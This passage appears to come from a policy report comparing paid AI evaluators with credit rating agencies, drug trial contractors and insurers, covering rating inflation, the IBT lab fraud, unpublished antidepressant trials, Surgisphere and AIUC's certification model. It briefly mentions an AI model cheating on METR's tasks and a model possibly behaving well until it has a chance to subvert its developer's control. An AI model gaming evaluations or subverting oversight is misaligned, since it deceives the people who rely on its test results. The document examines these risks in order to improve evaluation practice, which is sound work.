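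The type of competitor probably matters too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. It also found that regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business. A study cited by Becker and Milbourn found that S&P's arrival as a second agency made ratings of insurers more informative. A government that wants better AI evaluations therefore can't assume that either more or fewer evaluators would help.

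### Adjustments to the model's answer

Researchers can also test for bias by comparing an agency's ratings with the results of its own computer model. Griffin and Tang (2012) did this for 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency and found that the agency often made the AAA tranche larger than its main model justified. The 2009 draft of their paper reports that 84% of the adjustments were upward, and that on average they added 12.1 percentage points to the share of a CDO rated AAA.

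| CDOs, by how much AAA the model allowed | AAA share in the model | Adjustment | AAA share when sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | About 85% | About zero | 85.3% |

For a $500 million CDO in the lowest fifth, the adjustment turned about $134 million of lower-rated debt into AAA debt.

Griffin and Tang found that legitimate reasons for adjustment, such as insurance or an experienced manager that the model leaves out, did not explain the adjustments. They also found that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. According to the draft, only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007 met the agency's own default standard for that grade. The draft estimates that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and been worth about $86 billion less.

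These results show that the agency's judgement made ratings worse, but they do not prove that fees were the reason. A companion paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011), comes closer by comparing two departments of one agency. The departments had different financial incentives, and the one that issued new ratings made more favourable assumptions than the one that later monitored the same CDOs. Changes in the underlying debts and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the difference. CDOs given more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later.

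Competition also seems to have affected the adjustments. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies moved further above their models' results when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. This could happen if the second agency had loosened its assumptions to match the first. If issuers had only been shopping for the best rating, a second AAA should have indicated a lower risk of default.

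### Issuers who bought other services

Rating agencies also sell advice, including opinions on how a merger or other planned deal would affect a company's rating. An agency that has told a client to expect an A may find it awkward to give a BBB later. Studies of auditors who also sold consulting gave mixed results, but the evidence about rating agencies is less reassuring.

*Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) studied India, where a 2010 rule change made agencies disclose what issuers paid them for services other than ratings. Many issuers had ratings from several agencies, so the study could compare ratings of the same company in the same year from agencies that did and did not sell it other services. Agencies that sold other services rated the company 0.3 notches higher on average, and the difference grew with the amount paid.

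Companies that bought advice from an agency defaulted more often within a year than other companies with the same grade, especially those that paid the most. They should have defaulted no more often if their higher grades had reflected something good the agency learned while advising them. The study cannot fully establish whether the payments led to the generous grades or rewarded them, but investors who relied on the grades were worse off either way.

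The Indian agencies kept their rating and advisory businesses in separate subsidiaries, and several of the largest agencies belonged to S&P, Moody's or Fitch. Baghai and Becker think the disclosure rule may have discouraged some favouritism, in which case the effect would have been larger without it. Putting an AI evaluator's product sales in a separate company may not remove the conflict of interest.

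These four studies, on payment, competition, adjustment and advice, are all about biased judgement and contain little about withheld data. Withholding data may still have made the bias harder to catch in structured finance, where agencies that had not been hired couldn't see the details of a deal.

### A board to choose the agency

During the debate on the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board choose which agency would rate each structured product. Issuers would still pay for the ratings, but they could no longer reward a lenient agency by choosing it for their next deal.

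Congress settled for a study by the SEC. The law firm Orrick reports that the study, published in December 2012, compared the board with improving an existing rule on data access and with paying agencies in ways that encouraged accuracy. The study recommended only that supporters and critics discuss the findings at a roundtable. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, a list that runs to April 2026, includes no later study of assigned ratings, and the SEC has not created the board.

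Assigning agencies to issuers would stop issuers from shopping for ratings, but it would not by itself make ratings accurate. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) argues that accuracy would not follow from ending issuers' power to choose and pay the agencies. An agency with guaranteed work has no reason to inflate ratings to please issuers, but little reason to work hard either. The board could give more work to agencies with accurate records, though identifying them might take years of default data. It could also assign agencies at random, as researchers have done with auditors of factory pollution.

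### Opening the data to agencies that were not hired

The SEC tried to expose biased ratings by giving other agencies access to the data behind them. Under a 2009 amendment to its Rule 17g-5, an agency hired to rate a structured product must list the deal on a password-protected website. The issuer or bank that arranged the deal must keep a similar site and post everything there at the same time as it gives it to the hired agency. Other registered agencies can use the material after certifying to the SEC that they meet its conditions. They can then publish their own ratings, which might reveal that the hired agency's rating was too generous.

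Very few agencies seem to have asked for access to the websites that issuers must maintain under the rule. The evidence is a comment in the SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019), in which an industry group relayed what its issuer members had told it. Those members have an interest in calling the rule useless because they have to maintain the websites. But the SEC took the complaint seriously enough to order a further review, as Jessica Kane, then director of its Office of Credit Ratings, explained in Thomson Reuters' *SEC seeks input on ways to improve rules for credit rating agencies*.

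The likely reason is that an unhired agency has to pay analysts to study a deal and then gives its rating away. The evaluator in the worked example was in the same position, and lost $30,000 by searching for a failure and publishing it. AI developers who opened their models and records to every qualified evaluator might get a similarly poor response unless somebody also paid for the work. Some AI evaluators have an advantage over the rating agencies, because they already have grants for testing that no client has ordered.

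### Disclosure and limits on clients

Other rules require an agency that issues or changes a rating to describe its method and data, and to explain how sensitive the rating is to its assumptions. The agency must also attest that no other business activity influenced the rating. This attestation is a weak safeguard, because an analyst who sincerely believes it could sign even if a valuable client had swayed the rating.

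The Dodd-Frank Act also strengthened the requirements for agencies to disclose their rating histories and performance, and the SEC adopted detailed rules in 2014. A rating history shows when an agency assigned each grade and how it changed, so outsiders can calculate how often bonds with that grade later defaulted. This calculation is a good test of leniency only when there are many ratings. If BBB bonds have a 2% chance of default when rated by an honest agency and 4% when rated by a lenient one, a sample of 100 bonds would typically contain two defaults or four, a difference that could easily be luck. With 2,000 bonds, the numbers would be about 40 and 80, and the leniency would be obvious.

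The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of credit ratings or the methods behind them, though the SEC can check whether agencies follow their own procedures (Kane 2020). It can also ban certain conflicts of interest. For example, agencies may not rate products they helped to design, but Baghai and Becker doubt that this rule changes much, because ordinary feedback during a rating can look a lot like advice.

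A clearer rule bars an agency from issuing a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. Egan-Jones, which told the SEC in 2002 that agencies should separate ratings from consulting, recently applied for an exemption from this rule. An insurance company had requested so many ratings that it was likely to exceed the limit in 2025.

The SEC (2026) refused in March, reasoning that such a large client could exert substantial influence and that the risk might be greater because Egan-Jones usually gives its private ratings only to the client. Outsiders cannot point out that a rating looks too high if they cannot see it. In private lending, therefore, withholding ratings can again hide bias, decades after the issuer-pays model made most ratings public.

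Private ratings are a growing business. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 of them in 2025 with about 25 analysts, which is 128 per analyst, or roughly one every two working days. When Egan-Jones applied to rate government debt and asset-backed securities, the SEC questioned whether it had the resources "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity." Chief executive Sean Egan defended the company in a letter described in *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (Alternative Credit Investor, 2026), but the SEC turned down the application in August. This does not prove that the company's ratings are too high.

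### How far the comparison with AI goes

Evaluating an unreleased AI model is more like rating a CDO than an ordinary company bond. The developer controls access, so it can avoid an evaluator it expects to be harsh. It also has new models to test every few months, which makes it a valuable repeat client. Models that anyone can download are closer to company bonds, because evaluators can test them without permission, as METR did with DeepSeek's and Qwen's models.

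The 10% limit would be hard to apply to evaluators of the most advanced models. An evaluator funded entirely by client fees would need at least 11 clients to keep each below 10% of its revenue, and only a handful of companies build such models. The SEC gave temporary exemptions to two agencies with a similar problem, which rated securities backed by commercial mortgages, a market with few issuers, while they found other customers. An AI evaluator could likewise seek clients among banks, hospitals and other users of AI, or supplement its fees with grants.

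AI evaluators also face much less public checking than credit rating agencies, whose ratings can be compared with later defaults. Customers could test a claim that a guardrail stops 98% of attacks by counting the attacks that get through, provided somebody detects and records them. A claim that training gave a model no incentive to subvert its developer's control is much harder to check. The model might behave well for years because the claim is true, or because it has not yet had a good opportunity to misbehave. An evaluator that assesses ten models a year also produces far fewer than 2,000 comparable verdicts.

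Even defaults can take years to reveal a bad rating. Becker and Milbourn note that many corporate bonds receive their first rating ten or even twenty years before they mature. A developer may replace an AI model within months, so an evaluator's mistake could remain hidden because nobody uses the model any more. Reputation should therefore restrain an AI evaluator less than a rating agency, unless outsiders can inspect its tests and records soon after its verdict.

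A bond's grade can determine who may buy it, and Baghai and Becker found that side payments had a particularly large effect near grades that mattered for regulation and contracts. AI evaluators currently have an advantage here because most AI evaluations have no comparable pass mark. If laws, insurers or large customers begin to require one, developers close to the threshold will have more reason to press their evaluators for a favourable result.

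## What happened when drug companies owned the data from their contracted trials?

Drugs already have to meet an official standard, because a company cannot sell a new one in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company, called the sponsor, pays for the trials and usually controls the resulting data, but often hires a contract research organisation (CRO) to do much of the work. Researchers have therefore had decades to study what sponsors do with failure data they control, though they know much less about how CROs behave.

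### Who does the work and who decides

The sponsor normally decides what to compare the drug with and how to measure success, and sets this out in a plan called the protocol. A CRO may enter and store the patients' data, run the statistics, help write the paper and check that hospitals follow the protocol.

It's often unclear from a published paper who did which parts of a trial. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) therefore examined the protocols as well as the papers for 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Sponsors seemed to have written 68 of the protocols. The table shows who handled the data.

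| Task (69 trials) | Sponsor alone | Sponsor and CRO | CRO alone | Academic authors, alone or with others | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data | 32 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 16 |
| Storing data | 35 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Analysing data | 29 | 6 | 5 | 13 | 16 |

Academic authors analysed the data independently in only two trials. In at least 40 trials the sponsor could see results as they accumulated, and in 24 of these it could stop the trial for a broad range of reasons or for any reason. A sponsor could therefore end a trial while the drug happened to look good. Sponsors could also influence the published paper in 64 trials, usually because one of their employees was a co-author.

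Contracts and protocols strengthen drug companies' control over trial data. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* examined 32 trials funded entirely by industry. The sponsor owned the data in 19, and ownership was unclear in the other 13. In 29 of the 32, the protocol restricted the investigators' right to publish, and the pat
ients' consent documents did not mention the restriction.

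In 2005, Michelle Mello and colleagues asked administrators at 107 American medical schools which clauses they would accept in trial contracts with sponsors. More than 85% would refuse to let a sponsor decide whether results were published. But 41% would let a sponsor bar researchers from sharing the data with outsiders after the trial, while 34% would not.

Contract terms still vary a lot. The protocol for a trial of a back pain treatment, *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, makes the data the sponsor's exclusive property and bars anyone else from publishing without the sponsor's written consent. In *Abdominal Septic Shock*, the protocol for a trial of a blood-filtering device, a contract research organization stores the data, but the investigators and the sponsor jointly own the results. The sponsor reviews publications but cannot veto any correct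 fact.

A contract research organization (CRO) that keeps a failed trial private is therefore usually obeying its client, much as an AI evaluator does when it accepts a developer's redactions. The CRO cannot sell the data, so it gains nothing from being the only one to hold them. Lundh and colleagues argue that CROs are still not independent, since one that displeases sponsors may go out of business. This is plausible, but their study recorded who did each task and did not test whether CROs' analyses were more lenient than others'.

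### Fabricated studies at Industrial Bio-Test

The best-known fraud by a contractor involved animal tests at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), based near Chicago and once the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies. The article is based partly on internal documents from the chemical company Monsanto, IBT's largest customer.

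Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist at IBT, testified that wild rats got into the laboratory and mixed with the test animals. Dead animals decomposed in their cages, and staff replaced some with live ones without recording it. Smith watched his supervisor, Paul Wright, make up body weights that were missing from one study.

In April 1976 an FDA investigator, Adrian Gross, became suspicious of IBT's study of the arthritis drug naproxen because the results looked unrealistic. He went to the laboratory and read the raw records, which repeatedly used the abbreviation "TBD/TDA" for animals whose bodies were too badly decomposed to examine. The finished reports did not mention this. The FDA later audited 867 IBT studies and invalidated 618 of them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found 801 of IBT's pesticide tests invalid, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline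 for pesticide makers* (1983).

A grand jury indicted Wright and three other men in 1981 in *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, a case before the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The grand jury alleged that IBT had reported rat blood and urine tests that nobody had carried out, and had described two 14-month studies as lasting 18 months. Calandra, IBT's president, obtained a mistrial because he needed heart surgery. On October 21, 1983, the court found the other three guilty of mail fraud, and two of them also guilty of making false statements to the government.

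The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that other laboratories later found the products in the case to be safe. The fraud still did damage, because regulators had approved products without knowing whether they were safe. EPA (1983) described a long process of retesting many of the pesticides it had registered using IBT's data. American and Canadian regulators kept the names of the doubtful chemicals confidential until a Canadian newspaper obtained a list of 106 of them in 1980.

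### Did IBT's clients know?

The grand jury described both the government and IBT's clients as victims of the fraud. It alleged that an internal audit in April 1976 showed that IBT's studies for the pesticide maker Chemagro were false, and that the defendants hid the audit from Chemagro until July 1977. If so, IBT slanted its reports and also withheld failure data from the client that paid for the studies.

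Monsanto looks less like a victim in Rosner and Markowitz's account. Wright had worked at Monsanto before joining IBT, and returned to Monsanto in 1972 as its toxicology manager. In 1975, IBT sent Monsanto a draft report that called a Monsanto chemical "slightly tumorigenic", meaning it caused some tumours. A Monsanto manager asked for the wording "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT agreed. FDA inspectors later found strong evidence that Monsanto had known of inaccuracies in the final report of a study on one of its herbicides.

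Rosner and Markowitz have both been expert witnesses against Monsanto, so they have a conflict of interest too, though other people can check the documents they quote. In *Testing fraud* (2005), Monsanto presents itself as one of several pesticide makers that had relied on IBT, and says it repeated all the studies of its weedkiller Roundup. The Amicus Journal (1983) reported that prosecutors had hoped to prove at the trial that chemical company executives encouraged the fraud. The people convicted had run the tests at IBT, and their convictions do not show how much each client knew.

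### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA responded to IBT and similar cases with rules known as Good Laboratory Practice. Under the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978), a laboratory must:

- write a protocol before the study, and record the reason for every later change;
- correct data without hiding the original entry;
- keep the raw data, generally for at least two years after the FDA approves the product or five years after it receives the results, whichever is shorter;
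- have a quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, compare the final report with the raw data;
- let FDA inspectors examine and copy its records.

The FDA will not consider a study in support of an application if the laboratory refuses an inspection. It can also disqualify a laboratory, and may then presume that the laboratory's earlier studies are unacceptable. This gives clients a reason to avoid careless laboratories, whose favourable reports the FDA may reject. Inspectors are not allowed to routinely read the findings of a laboratory's quality unit, presumably so that its staff will write them frankly.

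The EPA adopted similar standards in 1983. By 1984, FDA inspectors had found that a large majority of toxicology laboratories complied, but fraud did not disappear. In 1991 the EPA announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories in Texas for falsifying pesticide data. The investigation led to the first charges against a chemical testing laboratory since the rules began.

These rules make fabrication harder, and nearly all of them would suit AI evaluation. An evaluator could keep its transcripts, log every change to a test and have a colleague from outside the project check the report against the records. But under them the client can still choose and pay the laboratory, and no one has to publish the results. The rules also do not apply to trials on people, where failure to publish has probably done the most harm.

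### The antidepressant trials that doctors did not see

Normally nobody can count the trials that companies leave unpublished. Antidepressants are an exception, because companies seeking approval for a drug must report all of its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving more than 12,000 patients, with what had appeared in medical journals. *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises the results:

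| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 antidepressant trials with published results, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of 74 trials (51%) to be positive. On average, the drugs' advantage over placebo looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that all the fluoxetine (Prozac) trials had published results, but two-thirds of the bupropion trials did not.

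The table shows both of the problems that affect AI evaluation. The 22 missing trials are withheld failure data, and the 11 trials that looked positive only in print are failures that were given a slanted account. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers these and newer trials, describes ten cases in which the published paper made a trial look positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or replacing the trial's main measure of success.

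Turner's comparison shows that negative trials went unpublished, but not who was responsible. A sponsor may have suppressed a result, the researchers may not have written it up, or a journal may have rejected it. Sponsors had the power and a motive to withhold results, and one lawsuit accused a company of doing so. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million case in 2004 over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. None of this is evidence about CROs, which may not have run the unpublished trials and would rarely have been free to publish them.

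Publication has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The drugs' apparent benefit was about 21% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. The old pattern was still clear for vilazodone, whose two positive trials appeared in journals while none of its five negative trials did.

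### Who pays and what trials find

Industry-funded trials also tend to favour the sponsor's product. In 2017, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 studies of this pattern, covering more than 8,000 trials. Its results were similar to those of earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of 106 trials funded jointly by industry and others.

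Drug companies could get more favourable results without dishonesty, because they have good reason to pay for a large trial only when a drug already looks promising. They can also compare the drug with a weak alternative, which is harder to defend, but a careful reader can at least see that choice in the paper.

Readers cannot see how the raw data was classified. Lundh and colleagues give the example of antidepressant trials that recorded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability" or "hospital admission". A statistician could analyse those categories perfectly and still miss the danger. AI tests carry the same risk, since someone has to decide whether an agent that deleted a file was misbehaving or had misunderstood its instructions. An outsider who receives only the final labels cannot check that decision.

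In the 2019–2022 study, 93% of trials analysed only by industry employees favoured the sponsor, compared with 87% of the others. This is weak evidence that independent analysis helps, because the difference could be due to chance. After the medical journal *JAMA* began requiring academic researchers to analyse industry trials independently, it published fewer of them. Sponsors may have taken their papers to less demanding journals, much as bond issuers shop for a rating. An AI evaluator that sets stricter conditions than its competitors could lose clients in the same way.

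### Surgisphere's private database

Contract research organizations (CROs) mostly handle other companies' data. Surgisphere, a small American health analytics company, is a closer comparison for an AI firm that builds its reputation on a private collection of failure data.

In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study that used Surgisphere's database to examine hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were trying against COVID-19. The study claimed to cover about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents and linked the drug to a higher risk of death. Three days later, the World Health Organization (WHO) paused its trial of hydroxychloroquine. *The New England Journal of Medicine* had already published another COVID-19 study based on Surgisphere's data.

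The data were easy to trust because respected academics had written the papers with Surgisphere's founder, Sapan Desai, and doctors urgently wanted answers. A database of that size also seemed more reliable than the small studies available at the time. Medical journals did not routinely ask for the raw data behind a paper, so their reviewers judged the methods and assumed the records were real.

Outsiders found the problem by comparing the results with public statistics. Surgisphere reported more COVID-19 deaths in Australia than the country had officially recorded by that date. The company said it had assigned a hospital to the wrong continent. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter about this and other oddities, and Desai's co-authors arranged an independent audit. Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset, saying this would violate its client agreements and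 duty of confidentiality. Desai's co-authors on the *Lancet* paper withdrew it on June 4, less than two weeks after publication, and the second journal's paper was retracted the same day.

An honest company might have to give the same excuse as Surgisphere, since hospitals do restrict the use of patients' records. Nobody could tell from the refusal whether the company was protecting real patients or hiding unreliable data. WHO resumed testing the drug in its trial but soon stopped, so unreliable data may even have supported a reasonable decision about the drug. Researchers still could not rely on the study, because they had no way to check it.

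The case shows how a private database can give a firm influence that its evidence does not justify, though it isn't an example of hoarding. A company that sells AI guardrails could avoid similar doubts if it let an auditor inspect a sample of its attack records under a confidentiality agreement, and none of the records would have to be published. If 300 randomly chosen records were all genuine, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the whole collection were false.

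### Registering trials and reporting the results

In a trial registry, researchers publicly record a trial before it begins, including its main measure of success. Suppose a company runs ten trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. There is a 40% chance that at least one will. If one does and the company publishes only that trial, the drug looks effective, but anyone who checks the registry can find the other nine. Readers can also see whether the published measure of success is the one the researchers originally chose.

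Leading medical journals began requiring trial registration in 2005. A 2007 US law then required sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. The deadline is normally one year after researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. Fines became possible only under a 2016 rule, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*.

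In 2015, WHO called for all trials to be registered and reported. Goldacre (2015) responded in *How to Get All Trials Reported* that such statements needed regular audits to find out who was ignoring them. Five years later, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre carried out such an audit. Of 4,209 trials whose results were due under the US law, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

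Universities often fail to report trials even though they usually have no product to protect. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted results in the registry for 46%. Within five years, they had reported results for 81% in the registry, a journal article or a conference presentation. Busy researchers and a lack of staff probably explain some of the missing results. An AI evaluator that publishes slowly may likewise have no commercial motive for the delay.

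Laws also miss many trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that in October 2020, thirty leading British universities had 1,468 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov whose results were overdue, but US law required results for only four of them. The law probably covered more than four, because the tracker behind these figures did not yet reflect a US court ruling from that February that extended the reporting duty to older trials.

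The improvement for newer antidepressants suggests, but doesn't prove, that registration and reporting laws helped. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and journals may have been more willing to publish them even when the drug failed.

### Access to the underlying records

Outsiders need the patient records to tell whether someone has classified suicidal behaviour as something else, because a registry entry cannot show this. Under controlled access, researchers apply with an analysis plan, promise to protect the patients' privacy and often work on a secure computer from which they cannot copy the data. This can address legitimate concerns about confidentiality while still letting outsiders check the sponsor's analysis.

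Open sharing of trial data is still unusual. Of the 409 industry-funded trials in the 2019–2022 study, five had made their data available to others, and the rest offered either no access or some other route to it. Controlled access helps only if people have the time and money to use it, which is probably why so few credit rating agencies asked for the data that the SEC had opened to them.

AI evaluators could offer controlled access to the transcripts behind a published failure rate. Outsiders could check the evaluator's labels without spreading working attacks, and other developers could look for the same weakness in their own models. The client would have to agree to this in the original contract, because it would be much less willing after a bad result.

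### Registering an AI test before running it

An evaluator could register a test by recording the model version, the number of attempts and what will count as failure. It could keep the questions private and publish a hash of them, which is a short code computed from the file containing the questions. Editing the file would change the code, so an auditor who is later shown the questions can recompute it and confirm that they are the original ones.

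METR published two very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one counting cheating as failure and the other counting it as success. A less scrupulous evaluator could have published only the one its client preferred. Registering the scoring rule in advance would have prevented that, but it would also have required METR to foresee the cheating. A registry should therefore allow changes if the evaluator gives its reasons, as Good Laboratory Practice does.

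Registration would also help reveal missing results. With a registry, the Belfer Center's researchers could have counted the tests that never led to a published report.

Registering every AI test would be impractical, because developers run them constantly and many of the most useful discoveries come from people trying things without a fixed plan. A narrower rule could cover only the tests that a company uses to support a safety claim. Customers, insurers or regulators would ignore any such test that the company had not registered beforehand, just as journals reject unregistered trials. Evaluators could still report an unexpected danger from an unregistered test.

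Deadlines for reporting drug trial results are too long for AI, which changes much faster. A drug stays the same for decades, so a trial result that arrives two years late can still help patients. A one-year deadline for AI would often produce reports about models that few people still use. A deadline of a few weeks after the test or the model's release would be more useful, with extra time for details of flaws the developer has not fixed.

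Frequent model changes also make it harder to combine results. Turner could pool several trials of the same drug, but an evaluator may test a model version only once before the developer changes it. Even if a company registered and published one test for each of five versions, readers would have only one result for the version they use. To learn whether a failure persists, evaluators would have to rerun the original test on each new version.

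AI also has no equivalent of the FDA records that made Turner's study possible. The FDA had nearly complete results because companies needed its approval to sell their drugs. Developers generally need no such approval to release a model, so a voluntary registry would contain only the tests they chose to enter. They would be most likely to leave out the tests they expected their models to fail.

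## Does it help if the evaluator also insures the system?

Some companies argue that evaluators will test more honestly if they also insure the systems they test, because they would have to pay for the damage if they passed a dangerous one. An evaluator that only tests systems keeps its fee whatever happens later. Insurers also hear about failures that developers would leave out of a voluntary registry, because customers report them when they file claims.

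Insurers have improved safety in other industries. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington research organisation.

Cristian Trout, who has worked on this question at the AI insurance startup AIUC, gives a reason it could help in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner gains nothing from protecting them and so spends too little on fire safety. An insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood gains from the protection of every house it insures.

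The same reasoning applies to failure data. If the evaluator in the worked example about secrecy also insured its 20 clients, an unfixed failure would cost it up to $200,000, so it would want all 20 to apply the fix. It would still have no financial reason to warn the other 80 companies, but if it insured 95 of the 100, only five would miss the warning.

### AIUC's standard, audits and policies

AIUC sells insurance, a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, and tests of whether an agent meets that standard. The standard requires safeguards such as a filter that catches made-up answers and a plan for handling incidents. Testers then attack the agent to see whether the safeguards work.

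AIUC shares this work with outside auditors. According to its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, accredited auditors assess a customer's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the evidence and issues the certificate. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accountants, names the security auditor Schellman as the first auditor AIUC authorised.

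| Task | Who does it | What they could lose if a certified agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Writing AIUC-1 | AIUC, with outside advisers | Reputation |
| Checking controls | Accredited audit firms | Reputation and accreditation |
| Attacking the agent and issuing the certificate | AIUC | Reputation, and part of its insurance income if the agent is insured |
| Paying claims | Partner insurers | Money, up to the policy limit |

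Some of the companies that advise on the AIUC-1 standard also have to meet it. KPMG, the first of the four largest accounting firms to have an agent certified, announced that it would join the consortium of more than 250 security leaders who help shape the standard. Gray Swan, which sells protection for AI models, also advises on it. These companies know a lot about how agents fail, but they could favour requirements that suit their own products.

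The company that builds the agent pays AIUC. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, AIUC's founders said that a certificate lasts a year, requires new technical tests every quarter and costs between five and six figures. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, has invested in AIUC. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested, as part of a $15 million round reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026.

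In February 2026, AIUC announced an insurance policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. The policy covers risks such as hallucinations (false statements by the AI) and data leaks. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) overstates how new the policy was, because Lloyd's of London had already introduced cover for losses from hallucinations.

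In October, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, launched a joint certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a report in which accountants assess how a company protects its customers' data (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). Professional rules already require accountants who issue SOC 2 reports to be independent of the client, which may make the SOC 2 part of the review more reliable, but those rules do not change who pays.

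AIUC also helps customers fix the problems its tests find. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Labenz that certain attacks succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round, and that added safeguards often cut the rate by 90%. AIUC's staff worked closely with one customer, which had two or three employees, to put the safeguards in place. AIUC then tests safeguards it helped choose, which is a mild form of self-review, and some of the improvement may be overfitting. Kvist said AIUC adds newly discovered attacks each quarter, which should reduce any overfitting.

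### Who pays when the tester is wrong?

When AIUC launched in July 2025, Kvist compared its independence to that of a credit rating agency. He argued in The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* that nobody would rely on Goldman Sachs to judge its own bonds, because "you look to Standard & Poor". The comparison was odd, since S&P's grades rose after it began charging issuers. When Labenz later asked how AIUC would avoid the agencies' mistakes, Kvist replied that Moody's had nothing at stake except trust, while insurance would give AIUC "skin in the game".

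AIUC's own stake is smaller than this suggests, because partner insurers pay the claims. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani said the company would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on those policies. After large losses, AIUC would receive little or nothing, but it would not have to cover them.

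An invented example shows how much depends on the details of such a contract. A testing firm charges $50,000 for a certificate and receives 20% of the insurer's profit. A developer asks it to certify a chatbot that has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million claim. The developer would pay a $200,000 premium, so the insurer should expect to lose $800,000 on the policy.

If the insurer calculates the firm's share separately for each policy, the firm gets its $50,000 fee and a 90% chance of another $40,000. Certifying the chatbot is then worth $86,000 on average to the firm, even though the insurer should expect to lose heavily on the policy. If the firm's share instead depends on the total profit from all its policies, and 50 other policies bring in $10 million without a claim, a $10 million claim on the chatbot would wipe out nearly all of the firm's $2 million share. Certifying the chatbot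 would then cost the firm $110,000 on average.

Dattani's description sounds more like the second contract. Kvist added that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. Both are reasons to test carefully, provided the losses appear soon enough. A lawsuit may take years, and by then the firm could have collected several years of fees and profit.

AIUC has no insurance income at risk when a customer buys only a certificate. Dattani expects almost every valuable use of AI to need outside testing but only some uses to need insurance. When a use needs only testing, AIUC is in the same position as any evaluator paid by its client, and its incentive to be honest comes from its reputation.

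### Harms above the limit

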